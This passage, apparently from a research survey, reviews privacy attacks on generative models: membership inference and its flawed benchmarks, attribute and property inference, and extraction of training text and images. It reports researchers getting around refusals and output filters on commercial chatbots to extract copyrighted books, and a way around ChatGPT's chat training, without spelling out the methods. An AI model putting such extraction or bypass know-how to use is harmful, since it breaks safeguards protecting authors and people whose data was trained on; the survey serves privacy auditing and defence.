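This attack reached an AUC of 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 on Claude Haiku 4.5. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it found 67%, 37% and 22% of the members on the same models. Scores vary a lot between studies. Yi and Li reported an AUC of 0.87 for their own attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the later study got only about 0.6 when it repeated the attack.

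The newer attack's success comes mostly from the added passages. On Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, it scored about 0.85 with them and between 0.55 and 0.62 without them. Token probabilities also help when a provider returns them, and they raised the AUC of Yi and Li's attack on GPT-4.1 mini from 0.85 to 0.94.

### Asking an image model to reproduce a picture

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an attack on image models that developers have trained further on a smaller collection. The attacker gives the model the caption of a picture suspected to be in that collection and measures how similar the generated pictures are to the original.

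Other attacks submit the image itself. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a service that returns variations of an uploaded image. The service adds noise to the image and then removes it, so each variation contains a random error as well as any error the model makes consistently. The attacker submits the image many times and averages the variations, which cancels out most of the random error. The attacker then compares the average with the original, expecting the remaining error to be smaller if the model was trained on the image. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* also submits the image, but with altered text instructions, and examines the model's response.

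| Attack | What the attacker sends | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting word pairs in artificial text | Nothing | The rest of the training data, and details of how the owner trained and prompted the model |
| Sampling the next word | Many prompts containing parts of the passage | Known non-members and, for the newer version, known members |
| Generating pictures from a caption | The caption | The suspected picture, for comparison |
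| Averaging variations | The picture, many times | A service that returns variations |
| Altering the instructions | The picture with different texts | A service that accepts pictures and text together |

Only the word-pair attack would work for someone who had simply downloaded a file of samples.

### When members and non-members differ

A fair test of membership inference needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Researchers who train their own model can split a collection at random, but outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial model trained on, so they have to guess which examples are members. WikiMIA, a popular test for language models, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later.

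Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a program can do well on such a test without ever querying the model. One of their programs simply looked for dates and labelled a passage a member if it mentioned none from 2023 or later. Another learned which words were typical of each group. These "blind" programs beat the best reported attack on all eight tests that they examined, including these five:

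| Test | Measure | Best attack | Blind program |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (older books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all dates against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

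Members and non-members can also differ in ways other than date. LAION-MI takes its non-members from a collection with foreign-language captions, which were translated into English and filtered to keep those that were hard to tell from members' captions. The two groups looked alike on average, but members' captions were much more likely to contain certain characters, including Russian letters that look like Latin ones. Using a narrow range of dates doesn't fully solve the problem. Scientific papers from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or one other telltale term.

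The high scores on GPT-5 and its rivals come from WikiMIA-25, which has the same flaw. Its members describe events from 2015 and 2016, while its non-members describe events from 2025. The later events could easily be harder for a model to predict because they happened after its training, even if it had never seen the exact passages about the earlier ones. On the original WikiMIA, the newest text-only attack found 35% to 41% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over four models, which is less than half the share that the blind program found.

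The passages attackers add to the prompt may make this worse, because they come from the same two periods. A passage from 2016 may be easier to predict after other passages from 2016, whether or not the model trained on it. That would fit another result on Pythia-6.9B, where replacing the added passages with correctly labelled ones from GitHub cut the AUC from 0.85 to 0.57. The attacks may still detect some real membership, but these tests can't show how much.

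### Results on matched sets

Attack scores usually fall when testers remove differences between members and non-members. According to *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026), earlier studies found that attacks on language models did no better than chance when members and non-members came from the same distribution. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested common attacks on cleanly separated sets and found that the attacks did worse than reported.

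*OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark that uses OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, so testers can check what it was trained on. The benchmark covers three stages of training. It matches members and non-members by date, quality and wording, and removes any non-member that shares more than 20% of its 13-word sequences with the training data. A second version has deliberately mismatched groups, so running an attack on both versions shows how much of the attack's score comes from the mismatch.

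Tests on diffusion models had similar problems. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that earlier studies had used mismatched datasets and models trained for too long, which memorise more than normal ones. Existing attacks failed on its corrected benchmark, and it warns people involved in copyright lawsuits not to rely on them. The 2026 attack that alters the text instructions may be an exception, because its designers report stronger signs of membership and tested it on groups with identical distributions. But the groups in LAION-MI also looked well matched, so it is worth running a blind program on the new data.

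As another control, *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same attack on a model trained on entirely different data. If the attack is 70% accurate on the target and 65% on the other model, only 5 percentage points can be due to membership.

### What a much stronger attacker can do

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) estimated how well an attacker could do with far more access and computing power. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on a public collection of web text. In each experiment, they trained each model on a random half of the texts, so members and non-members had the same distribution.

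For each text, the attacker has 128 reference models, about half of which trained on it. The attacker measures each model's loss on the text, meaning how badly the model predicts it, and fits one bell curve to the losses of models that trained on the text and another to the rest. The score is

p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

where the loss is the target's and the two functions are the heights of the curves at that point. A text-only attacker can't see the loss and has to estimate it from samples.

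Even this attack had only modest success against models trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, with no steady trend as the models grew. Doubling the number of reference models barely helped. Repeated training made much more difference, raising the AUC against one model from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

These results suggest that text-only attacks on the average item will do poorly against models trained in one pass. They don't set a firm limit for commercial models, which are much larger and may be trained on some texts many times. When Hayes and colleagues kept the training set the same, larger models leaked more.

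They also found that many decisions about single texts depended on luck. They trained a model with 302 million parameters 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. The AUC hardly varied, at about 0.75, but the decisions did. If a share θ of the 127 models leads the attacker to call a text a member, two randomly chosen models disagree with a probability of about

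2θ(1 − θ)

The rate at which an attacker's answers about a text disagree across versions of the target model is zero if the answers are always the same and 50% if they split evenly. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. For these texts, the losses of models trained with and without the text overlapped so much that small changes could push the score across the threshold. The order of training probably contributed, because texts used late in training tended to be easier to identify. An attacker has only one version of the target, so they can't tell which of their answers were correct by chance.

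### Whole collections, and proof

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes single items as almost undetectable but whole datasets as much easier to test, as with the grouped photographs earlier. Pooling items can also magnify a mismatch between the groups being compared, so a slight difference in dates could make a whole archive look like training data even if the model trained on none of it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that membership attacks can't serve as evidence in practice, because outsiders can't reliably measure how often the attacks make false accusations. Measuring this requires knowing how an attack would score the same items if the model had not trained on them, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out. Comparing the items with newer ones isn't a fair substitute, because the attack may be detecting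 the difference in dates. A photographer who had chosen at random which half of her pictures to publish could use the unpublished half as a fair comparison, but few people would have thought to do that in advance.

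## Inferring personal attributes and properties of the dataset

Attackers use attribute inference to learn what a person's record contained, which may matter more to them than whether the record was in the training data. They use property inference to learn about the training set as a whole, and it often works on models where membership inference does little better than chance.

### Predicting the missing attribute

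Suppose an attacker has a published table of artificial hospital records and knows everything about a patient except one sensitive value. Stadler and colleagues treat guessing that value as an ordinary prediction problem. The attacker splits the table into X, the columns whose values they know for the patient, and y, the sensitive column, and fits

y = Xw + ε

where w is a list of weights, one per known attribute, and ε is a normally distributed error. The attacker first subtracts each column's average, so the formula needs no constant term. Here is a tiny table with two known attributes and one sensitive one:

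| Age | Severity of illness | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 |
| 60 | 3 | 9 |

The column averages are 50, 2 and 5, and the best fit is

days = 5 + 0.1 × (age − 50) + 2 × (severity − 2)

For a patient aged 70 with a severity of 3, the formula gives 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 days. It misses each of the four records by one day. To estimate the variance of the error, the attacker divides the sum of the squared misses by the number of records minus the number of known attributes, which gives 4 / (4 − 2) = 2. The typical error is the square root of this, about 1.4 days, and the attacker's guess is a bell curve of that width centred on 9. Stadler and colleagues score the attack by the height of this curve at the true value. If the sensitive attribute is a category, such as race, they use a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

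*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) explains that an attacker can also adapt a membership attack to infer a person's diagnosis. The attacker writes one version of the person's record for each possible diagnosis, tests whether each version was in the training data, and picks the most likely one. This works only if the membership attack can distinguish records that differ in a single value.

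### Correlation or leak?

The main objection to these attacks is that a correct guess may simply follow from a true correlation in the population. Older and sicker patients stay longer in most hospitals, so the formula above might work just as well for someone who had never been to this one. Stadler and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's advantage:

P(correct guess if her record was in the data) − P(correct guess if it was not)

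If the two chances are 90% and 89%, her record added only one percentage point, and the attacker learned almost everything from other people's records. If the chances are 90% and 40%, her record added 50 points.

Stadler and colleagues compared the advantage an attacker gets from raw and artificial data, using five unusual patients in the Texas hospital records. An attacker with the raw table can read off the missing value if only one record matches the known facts. Artificial tables removed almost all the attacker's advantage in guessing length of stay for all five patients. Conventional anonymisation, such as grouping categories and capping extreme values, barely reduced it for three.

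Artificial data did little to improve the protection of race. Stadler and colleagues looked closely at one patient and found that even the raw data gave the attacker only a small advantage, because the attacker could guess that patient's race about as well from other patients' records.

### Isolating what one record leaks

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) object in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* that Stadler and colleagues' attack can succeed on people who were never in the data. That is a fair criticism of the attack's raw success rate, but its advantage already subtracts those successes. In their own test, Annamalai and colleagues replace the victim's secret value with the result of a coin toss before training the generator. No correlation in the population can predict the toss, so an attacker without the samples is right 50%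 of the time, and any reliable improvement on that must come from the victim's record.

Their attacker doesn't know how the generator works, but does know every attribute except the secret one for everybody in the training set. If the secret attribute is sex, the attack has four steps:

1. Choose a group, such as married people with jobs, and find the share of women among the matching artificial records.
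2. Multiply this share by the number of real people in the group. If the share is 30% and ten real people match, about three of them should be women.
3. Repeat this for thousands of groups.
4. Give each real person an unknown value between 0 (man) and 1 (woman), find the values that fit all the estimates with the smallest total error, and round them.

Each estimate reveals little about any one person. But everyone belongs to many groups, and few combinations of values fit all the estimates closely.

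The training sets had 1,000 records, and the victims were chosen at random from those with a unique combination of known attributes. The table shows how often the attack was right about the victim when the generator was RAP, which adjusts artificial records until their statistics match those of the real data.

| Artificial records released | Census data: sex | Fire-service calls: whether the unit had advanced life support |
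|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

Releasing more records helps the attacker because it makes the statistics more precise. An owner who tests a table of 1,000 records and then publishes a million could badly underestimate the risk. The attack did no better than chance against CTGAN at any size, but CTGAN's tables also reproduced the real statistics poorly.

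These results show that ordinary people's records can leak, whereas Stadler and colleagues' membership attack had almost no success on people chosen at random. But few attackers know all the other columns for everyone in a dataset. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker can know them when an agency publishes the same survey both with names removed and as artificial data. The US Survey of Income and Program Participation is published in both forms.

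### Does a population inference violate privacy?

Artificial data should preserve correlations, so preventing every statistical inference would defeat its purpose. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore count an inference as a privacy violation only if the artificial data reveals significantly more about a person when her record is in the original dataset. The guidance they cite from European and UK regulators describes the risk more broadly, as deducing one attribute from others "with significant probability". Read literally, this description could cover a guess about someone who was never in the original dataset.

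Despite this objection, such inferences can harm people whether or not their own records were in the data. Suppose an insurer learns from synthetic records that people with a certain set of prescriptions usually have HIV, and refuses to cover an applicant who takes them. If she doesn't have HIV, she has been refused cover because of other people's records.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A data owner can reduce leakage by limiting how much each record affects the generator. That would not protect the applicant if the insurer relied on a correlation in the population. To protect her, the owner would have to withhold the correlation, or the law would have to restrict what insurers can do with it.

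### Estimating a share of the training set

Property inference relies on samples having roughly the same distribution as the training data. If 30% of the training faces are men, about 30% of the generated faces should be too. When the property is a column in a published table, the attacker only has to count the rows with each value.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) published the first property inference attack on generative models in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*. The attacker collects samples from the model, uses a classifier to label each one as having the property or not, and takes the share that have it as an estimate of the share in the training data. Zhou and colleagues trained 40 target models for each of five tasks, with true shares from 30% to 70%. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

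| Training data | Share to estimate | Error, 20,000 random samples | Error, 100 chosen latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 celebrity photographs | Men | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 10,800 Asian faces | Men | – | 7.2 |
| 10,800 Asian faces | People aged 18 to 20, as opposed to 30 to 39 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| 3,000 handwritten digits | Zeros, as opposed to ones | – | 4.9 |
| 4,200 census records | People earning over $50,000 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

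The true shares were 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, so an attacker who always answered 50% would be off by 12 points on average. Compared with that, the estimates from random samples were very good for the celebrities and the census records, but only slightly better for age.

For the last column, the attacker first trains 100 shadow models on datasets with known shares. They then adjust a set of latent codes until the samples each shadow model generates from them show roughly that model's known share, and submit the same codes to the target. The attacker uses the shadow models only to choose the codes, not to correct the final estimate.

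On most tasks, chosen codes usually beat random ones when the attacker had fewer than about 150 samples. With 256 random samples, chance typically causes an error of only about 3 points, so an attacker who can get a few hundred samples has little reason to train 100 GANs.

Collecting more samples can't correct the classifier's mistakes. One ready-made gender classifier labelled 56% of a set of real Asian faces as men when only 30% were. When Zhou and colleagues used it on samples from GANs trained on such faces, the average estimate was 59% men.

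An attacker who knows the classifier's error rates could correct for them, although Zhou and colleagues didn't. If it labels a share a of young people as young, and a share b of older people as young, then

observed share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the true share of young people. Solving for p gives

p = (observed share − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a is 80%, b is 20% and the true share is 30%. The classifier's estimate will be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and the correction gives (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 30%. The correction would be less accurate if the classifier's error rates were different for generated faces than for real ones.

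### Why it can work where membership inference fails

The share of training examples with some attribute is an average over the whole dataset, so a model can reproduce it without memorizing any particular example. In a set of 40,000 photographs, adding one photograph of a man changes the share of men by at most 0.0025 percentage points. An estimate from 20,000 generated samples is typically off by about 0.3 points due to chance. This error is more than a hundred times too large to detect the addition of one photograph, but easily small enough to distinguish a dataset that is 30% men from one that is 40% men.

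Reducing overfitting does little to stop property inference, and may help the attacker by making the samples more representative of the training data. Differential privacy also offers limited protection, because it restricts the effect of each record, not the combined effect of thousands.

Zhou and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' nearest-sample attack on a GAN trained on 2,048 celebrity photographs, 30% of which showed men, and the attack's AUC was only 0.52. When they used the estimated gender ratio to make the attack favour women, the AUC rose to 0.61. It probably rose because women were more common among the members than among the non-members, so the increase is weak evidence that the attack got better at recognising individual photographs.

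### Diffusion models and language models

*Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* (2024) found property inference more accurate on diffusion models than on GANs or VAEs, because diffusion models cover their training data more evenly. GANs can suffer from mode collapse, producing some kinds of item far too often. In one test, zeros made up half of the training digits but 80% of a GAN's samples. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also describes diffusion models as broadly vulnerable, whether they generate images or tables. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the method to models that generate networks of linked items, where the attacker calculates the property directly from the generated networks.

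To attack a language model, the attacker needs a prompt that leads the model to write text similar to its training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They generated 2,000 texts from each of three prompts, such as "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question", and had GPT-4o label the patient's sex in each text.

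They also tried an attack based on how often the model uses certain words, such as "his" and "ovaries". For this, the attacker trains at least 35 shadow models on similar conversations with known shares of female patients. The table shows the average error in percentage points for Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

| Attack | Model trained on whole conversations | Model trained only to write the doctor's answers |
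|---|---|---|
| Counting female patients in the samples | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Word frequencies and shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Asking the model for the share | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Counting how often a property appears in generated samples is very accurate when the model has learned to write the patient's part, and 500 samples were enough to bring the error below 2 percentage points. A model trained only on the answers learns much less about how patients describe themselves. The patients it generates probably reflect its earlier training instead. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 made about 63% of patients female.

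The word-frequency attack works better on such a model, but it requires similar data and knowledge of the training method as well as samples. It also depends on knowing which model the owner started from. When the attacker used Llama 3 to imitate a target based on Llama 1, the error for true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, no better than always answering 50%.

Both the patient and the doctor usually mention the illness, so counting diagnoses worked fairly well after either kind of training. For models trained on whole conversations, the error was 0.6 points for mental disorders (5.1% of the data), 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%), and 4.6 points for childbirth (10.6%). Llama 3 rarely generated text about childbirth before fine-tuning, perhaps because its safety training discouraged the subject.

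Small errors are less impressive than they look when the property is rare. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), Huang, Yadav and colleagues estimated the share of medical calculations in a training set that used a certain kidney formula. The true share was 3%, 5% or 7%. On models trained on whole texts, counting was off by about 1.0 percentage point, but always answering 5% would have been off by only 1.3. On models trained only on answers, counting was off by about 21 points.

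### Business secrets and fairness audits

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because it does not target a particular person. It makes an exception for datasets that come from one person or a few people. If a phone trains a model on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is also a fact about the owner.

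For larger datasets, the harm is mostly to the organisation that holds the data. Huang and colleagues give the examples of a company whose support chatbot reveals that most of its customers have low incomes, and a hospital that fears stigma if people learn how many of its patients have HIV.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using the same attack to check whether a GAN's training data underrepresents some groups, which an auditor could do without the developer's help. But an unbalanced set of samples doesn't prove that the training data was unbalanced, since mode collapse could also unbalance the samples. The auditor's classifier may also be biased, like the one that nearly doubled the share of men among Asian faces.

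A developer can also mislead the auditor. Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider could label its own samples and release only a selection with a more acceptable balance. The method in the 2026 study of language models retrains a finished model to produce a chosen share, such as equal numbers of male and female patients. It is meant to protect confidential data, but the study acknowledges that developers could use it to hide demographic bias.

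## Recovering training items from outputs

Someone testing for membership already has the item in question, whereas someone attempting training-data extraction may not know what will turn up. Most extraction attacks have three steps:

1. Generate many samples.
2. Pick out the ones most likely to be copies.
3. Check those against known data.

The first step takes only time and money. The second is harder because nearly all samples are new, and the third usually requires data that an outsider doesn't have.

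### Searching GPT-2's text

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. They generated a third of the samples without a prompt and another third from a prompt of a few tokens taken from the web. For the rest, they started at a very high temperature and lowered it over the first 20 tokens. This produced varied openings but let the model continue a memorised passage if it started one.

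"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" first ranked GPT-2's samples by perplexity, but many of the most predictable ones just repeated a phrase such as "I love you". A better filter compared each sample's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so text that GPT-2 predicts easily but the program can't shrink much is more likely to be a copy. This filter is in effect a membership test, and it uses the model's output probabilities, so the attack needs more than access to samples.

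Carlini and colleagues searched the web for each of 1,800 candidate outputs, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. The candidates included 604 different training items, 16 of which contained private individuals' contact details. With the best combination of opening and filter, 67 of the 100 candidates were training items. The study does not report a cost.

### Images that keep coming back

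An attacker who cannot see the model's probabilities can look for samples that recur. A diffusion model normally produces a different image each time it starts from new noise, so if the same image keeps appearing, the model has probably memorised it.

In their study of diffusion models, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its pictures were nearly identical. Because pictures with the same grey background often scored as similar, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged the similarity of two pictures by their worst-matching pair of tiles. They confirmed 94 copies by checking against the training set, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. When they ranked the candidates by how closely the repeated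 pictures matched, they could identify 50 copies without a false alarm.

An image must appear in about 2% of the samples to reach ten out of 500, so this test misses images the model copies only occasionally. The attack also relied on captions from the training set. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, cut the computation by several orders of magnitude and recovered images from Midjourney v4, a commercial service. He also found "template verbatims", which reproduce most but not all of a training image, so comparing whole images can miss them.

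An attacker can't repeat a prompt if the model doesn't accept prompts. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 such models on halves of CIFAR-10, generated about a million pictures and compared each one with the training set. They found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. Distance alone didn't reliably identify copies. One generated blue sky was at a distance of 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training skies were just as close. A real copy of another image was at a distance of 0.07, while almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away. They therefore divided each distance by the average distance to the 50 nearest training images, which an attacker without the training set can't do.

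### ChatGPT, and the problem of checking

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. When they used ordinary requests, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages. They then found a way around its chat training and, with $200 of queries, extracted more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The method worked on no other commercial model they tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

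The researchers counted a passage as a copy if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. To choose that length, they compared the collection with news articles written after its largest datasets were made. Apart from quotations, the articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with it, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe.

Looking for recurring passages would have worked badly here because ChatGPT produced over 93% of the copied passages only once. Checking outputs for copied text was also much harder than querying the model. The searches for the whole study, which covered many other models too, took three weeks on a machine with 1.4 terabytes of memory. Even so, in a sample of 494 outputs, the automatic search found only 70 copies, while searching the web by hand found 150.

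Checking outputs against a public collection is less useful to a real attacker than to researchers, because it can't confirm private passages, and the attacker could have read the public ones on the web. An attacker can still confirm some items directly, such as by opening a link or trying a password. Personal details are riskier to trust. Researchers could confirm them in 86% of the ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain them, and the rest may have been invented.

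### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They had to get around safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before either would begin, and later had to get around an output filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best runs on the first Harry Potter novel, with the cost of the requests for more text.

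| Model | Requests | Cost | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the results aren't a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more.

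Harry Potter was also an unusually easy target. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, mostly ones that an open model was known to have memorised, and most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them out of copyright. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for one novel, and also for a control novel published after the models were trained. Asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events, and although no passage was close enough to the original to count as recovered, an attacker without the book might easily have taken the scenes for the real text.

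The tests date from August and September 2025, and newer models have replaced all four. However, newer models can still reproduce training text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI abandoned a coding benchmark after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

### When a match is a copy

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports extracting even more text, up to 85–90% of a book, from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after training them further on other books. An attacker would need permission to train the model as well as query it, so this isn't sample-only access.

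Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the headline figure is invalid. To produce that figure, the researchers prompted each model with a detailed summary of every excerpt, about half as long as the excerpt, and collected 100 answers to each prompt. They then counted any run of five words that matched the book. The generated text was about a hundred times as long as the book, so many short runs could match by chance or because the summary suggested them.

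Cooper co-wrote the study of commercial models, so he isn't sceptical of extraction in general. He accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real copies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports two controls, using unrelated books and text generated from them, but these apparently don't test how much a summary of the same book reveals. The evidence therefore supports claims of long extracts from some books better than claims of near-complete extraction.

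Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how to measure false matches. They gave OLMo 2 the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether the model's next ten tokens matched the real text. The tokens matched for 7.5% of passages in its training data and 1.8% of similar passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably predictable text.

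The same comparison can be used to judge a single passage. Suppose a tester measures how likely the model is to produce it, then does the same for N similar passages the model has never seen. If k of those score at least as high, the tester calculates

(k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 999 unseen passages and k = 4, the result is 0.5%, which means an unseen passage would rarely score that high. This is good evidence of memorisation only if the two groups are well matched, which they were not in the flawed membership tests.

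### What makes an item recoverable

The number of times an item is repeated in the training data matters most for whether it can be recovered. Carlini and colleagues found a web page in GPT-2's training data that listed many Reddit links, some of them dozens of times. They gave the model the start of a link and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred at least 33 times. A version with 345 million parameters produced about half of those links, and the smallest produced none.

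Counting the documents that contain a string can hide how many times a model trained on it. GPT-2 memorised one 87-character string that appeared in only one document, but ten times within it. GPT-2 trained on its data about 12 times, so it processed the string roughly 120 times.

Untargeted searches also recover more training text from larger models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues generated a billion tokens with each of two versions of LLaMA, and recovered about 630,000 different 50-token passages from the 7-billion-parameter version and 2.9 million from the 65-billion-parameter version. Longer training has a similar effect, because it repeats every item.

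Rarity can make an item easier to memorise, but doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise it. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual images in the training set of Imagen, a Google image model, and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the set. The same method recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion. Imagen was larger than Stable Diffusion and had trained for longer on fewer images.

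Some items also seem easy for any model to memorise. When trained on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model memorised 1,280 images and a GAN memorised 361, with 244 in common. If each had memorised images at random, we would expect about ten in common.

How much memorized text a model outputs can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but it continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Carlini and colleagues found 273 of their copies of training text by prompting the model with short pieces of web text. None of those short prompts reliably produced the same copy again, but nearly all the copies reappeared when the model was given all the text that had come before them.

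A chatbot may fail to complete a memorised passage even when given the correct opening. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already output and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75%. A low score on this standard test can therefore reflect a failure to continue text on request rather than a lack of memorisation.

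*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) found that attacks that use a known context to recover personal details can also work when the context is not in its original language.

### One try or many

The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The test usually makes one attempt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with a probability. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n random samples would produce it at least once with probability p. The formula for repeated queries gives this probability.

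The two tests can disagree in either direction. Suppose the model gives 49 of a passage's last 50 tokens a probability of 98% each. At the remaining position, it gives the correct token 30% and a wrong one 40%. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, so the passage seems safe, but a random sample reproduces all 50 tokens with probability 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.3, or about 11%. If another passage has a probability of 90% for every token, greedy decoding copies it every time, but a random sample does so with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or only 0.5%.

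| Passage | Greedy try | Chance per sample | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak token | Fails | 11% | 26 |
| All tokens at 90% | Succeeds | 0.5% | 580 |

Measured totals also depend on how long the attacker keeps going. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found about 590,000 different 50-token passages in a billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. Generating 500 times as much text raised the total to more than 30 million, or about 50 times as many. Counting near-exact copies as well raises the measured risk significantly, according to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*

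Someone who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely it is to produce a passage without sampling it, and so can detect memorisation that no attacker could exploit. In a test of one book on Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a 50-token ending could count as memorised if its probability was above 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. At that probability, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²⁷ samples for a 95% chance of seeing the ending. They therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce it.

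### Some items, a chosen item or most of the data

The evidence that attackers can recover some training items is very strong. It covers text, images and long DNA sequences, which *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) recovered from the outputs of a released model, Evo 2 7B. Attackers who only want to show that a model leaks can count any training item they recover.

Recovering a chosen item is much less reliable. Famous books are the best case, since they are widely copied and anyone can find their opening words. Even so, *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, found that the amount memorised varied enormously across 200 books and several models. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures they tried on Imagen, and about 0.03% of the 350,000 on Stable Diffusion. Those pictures were the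 most likely to be recovered, so the chance is presumably far lower for an ordinary photograph that appears only once in the training data.

No experiment has recovered most of a large model's training set. Attacks on GPT-Neo 6B recovered nearly a gigabyte of text, roughly 0.25% of the approximately 400 gigabytes it was trained on. When prompted with 50 tokens of context from their training data, many language models reproduce about 1% of that data. The estimate of how much a model can store also suggests that a large training set is mostly not memorised. A small private collection lacks this protection, because a large model has room to memorise it if trained on it for long enough.

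## Training a copy on the samples

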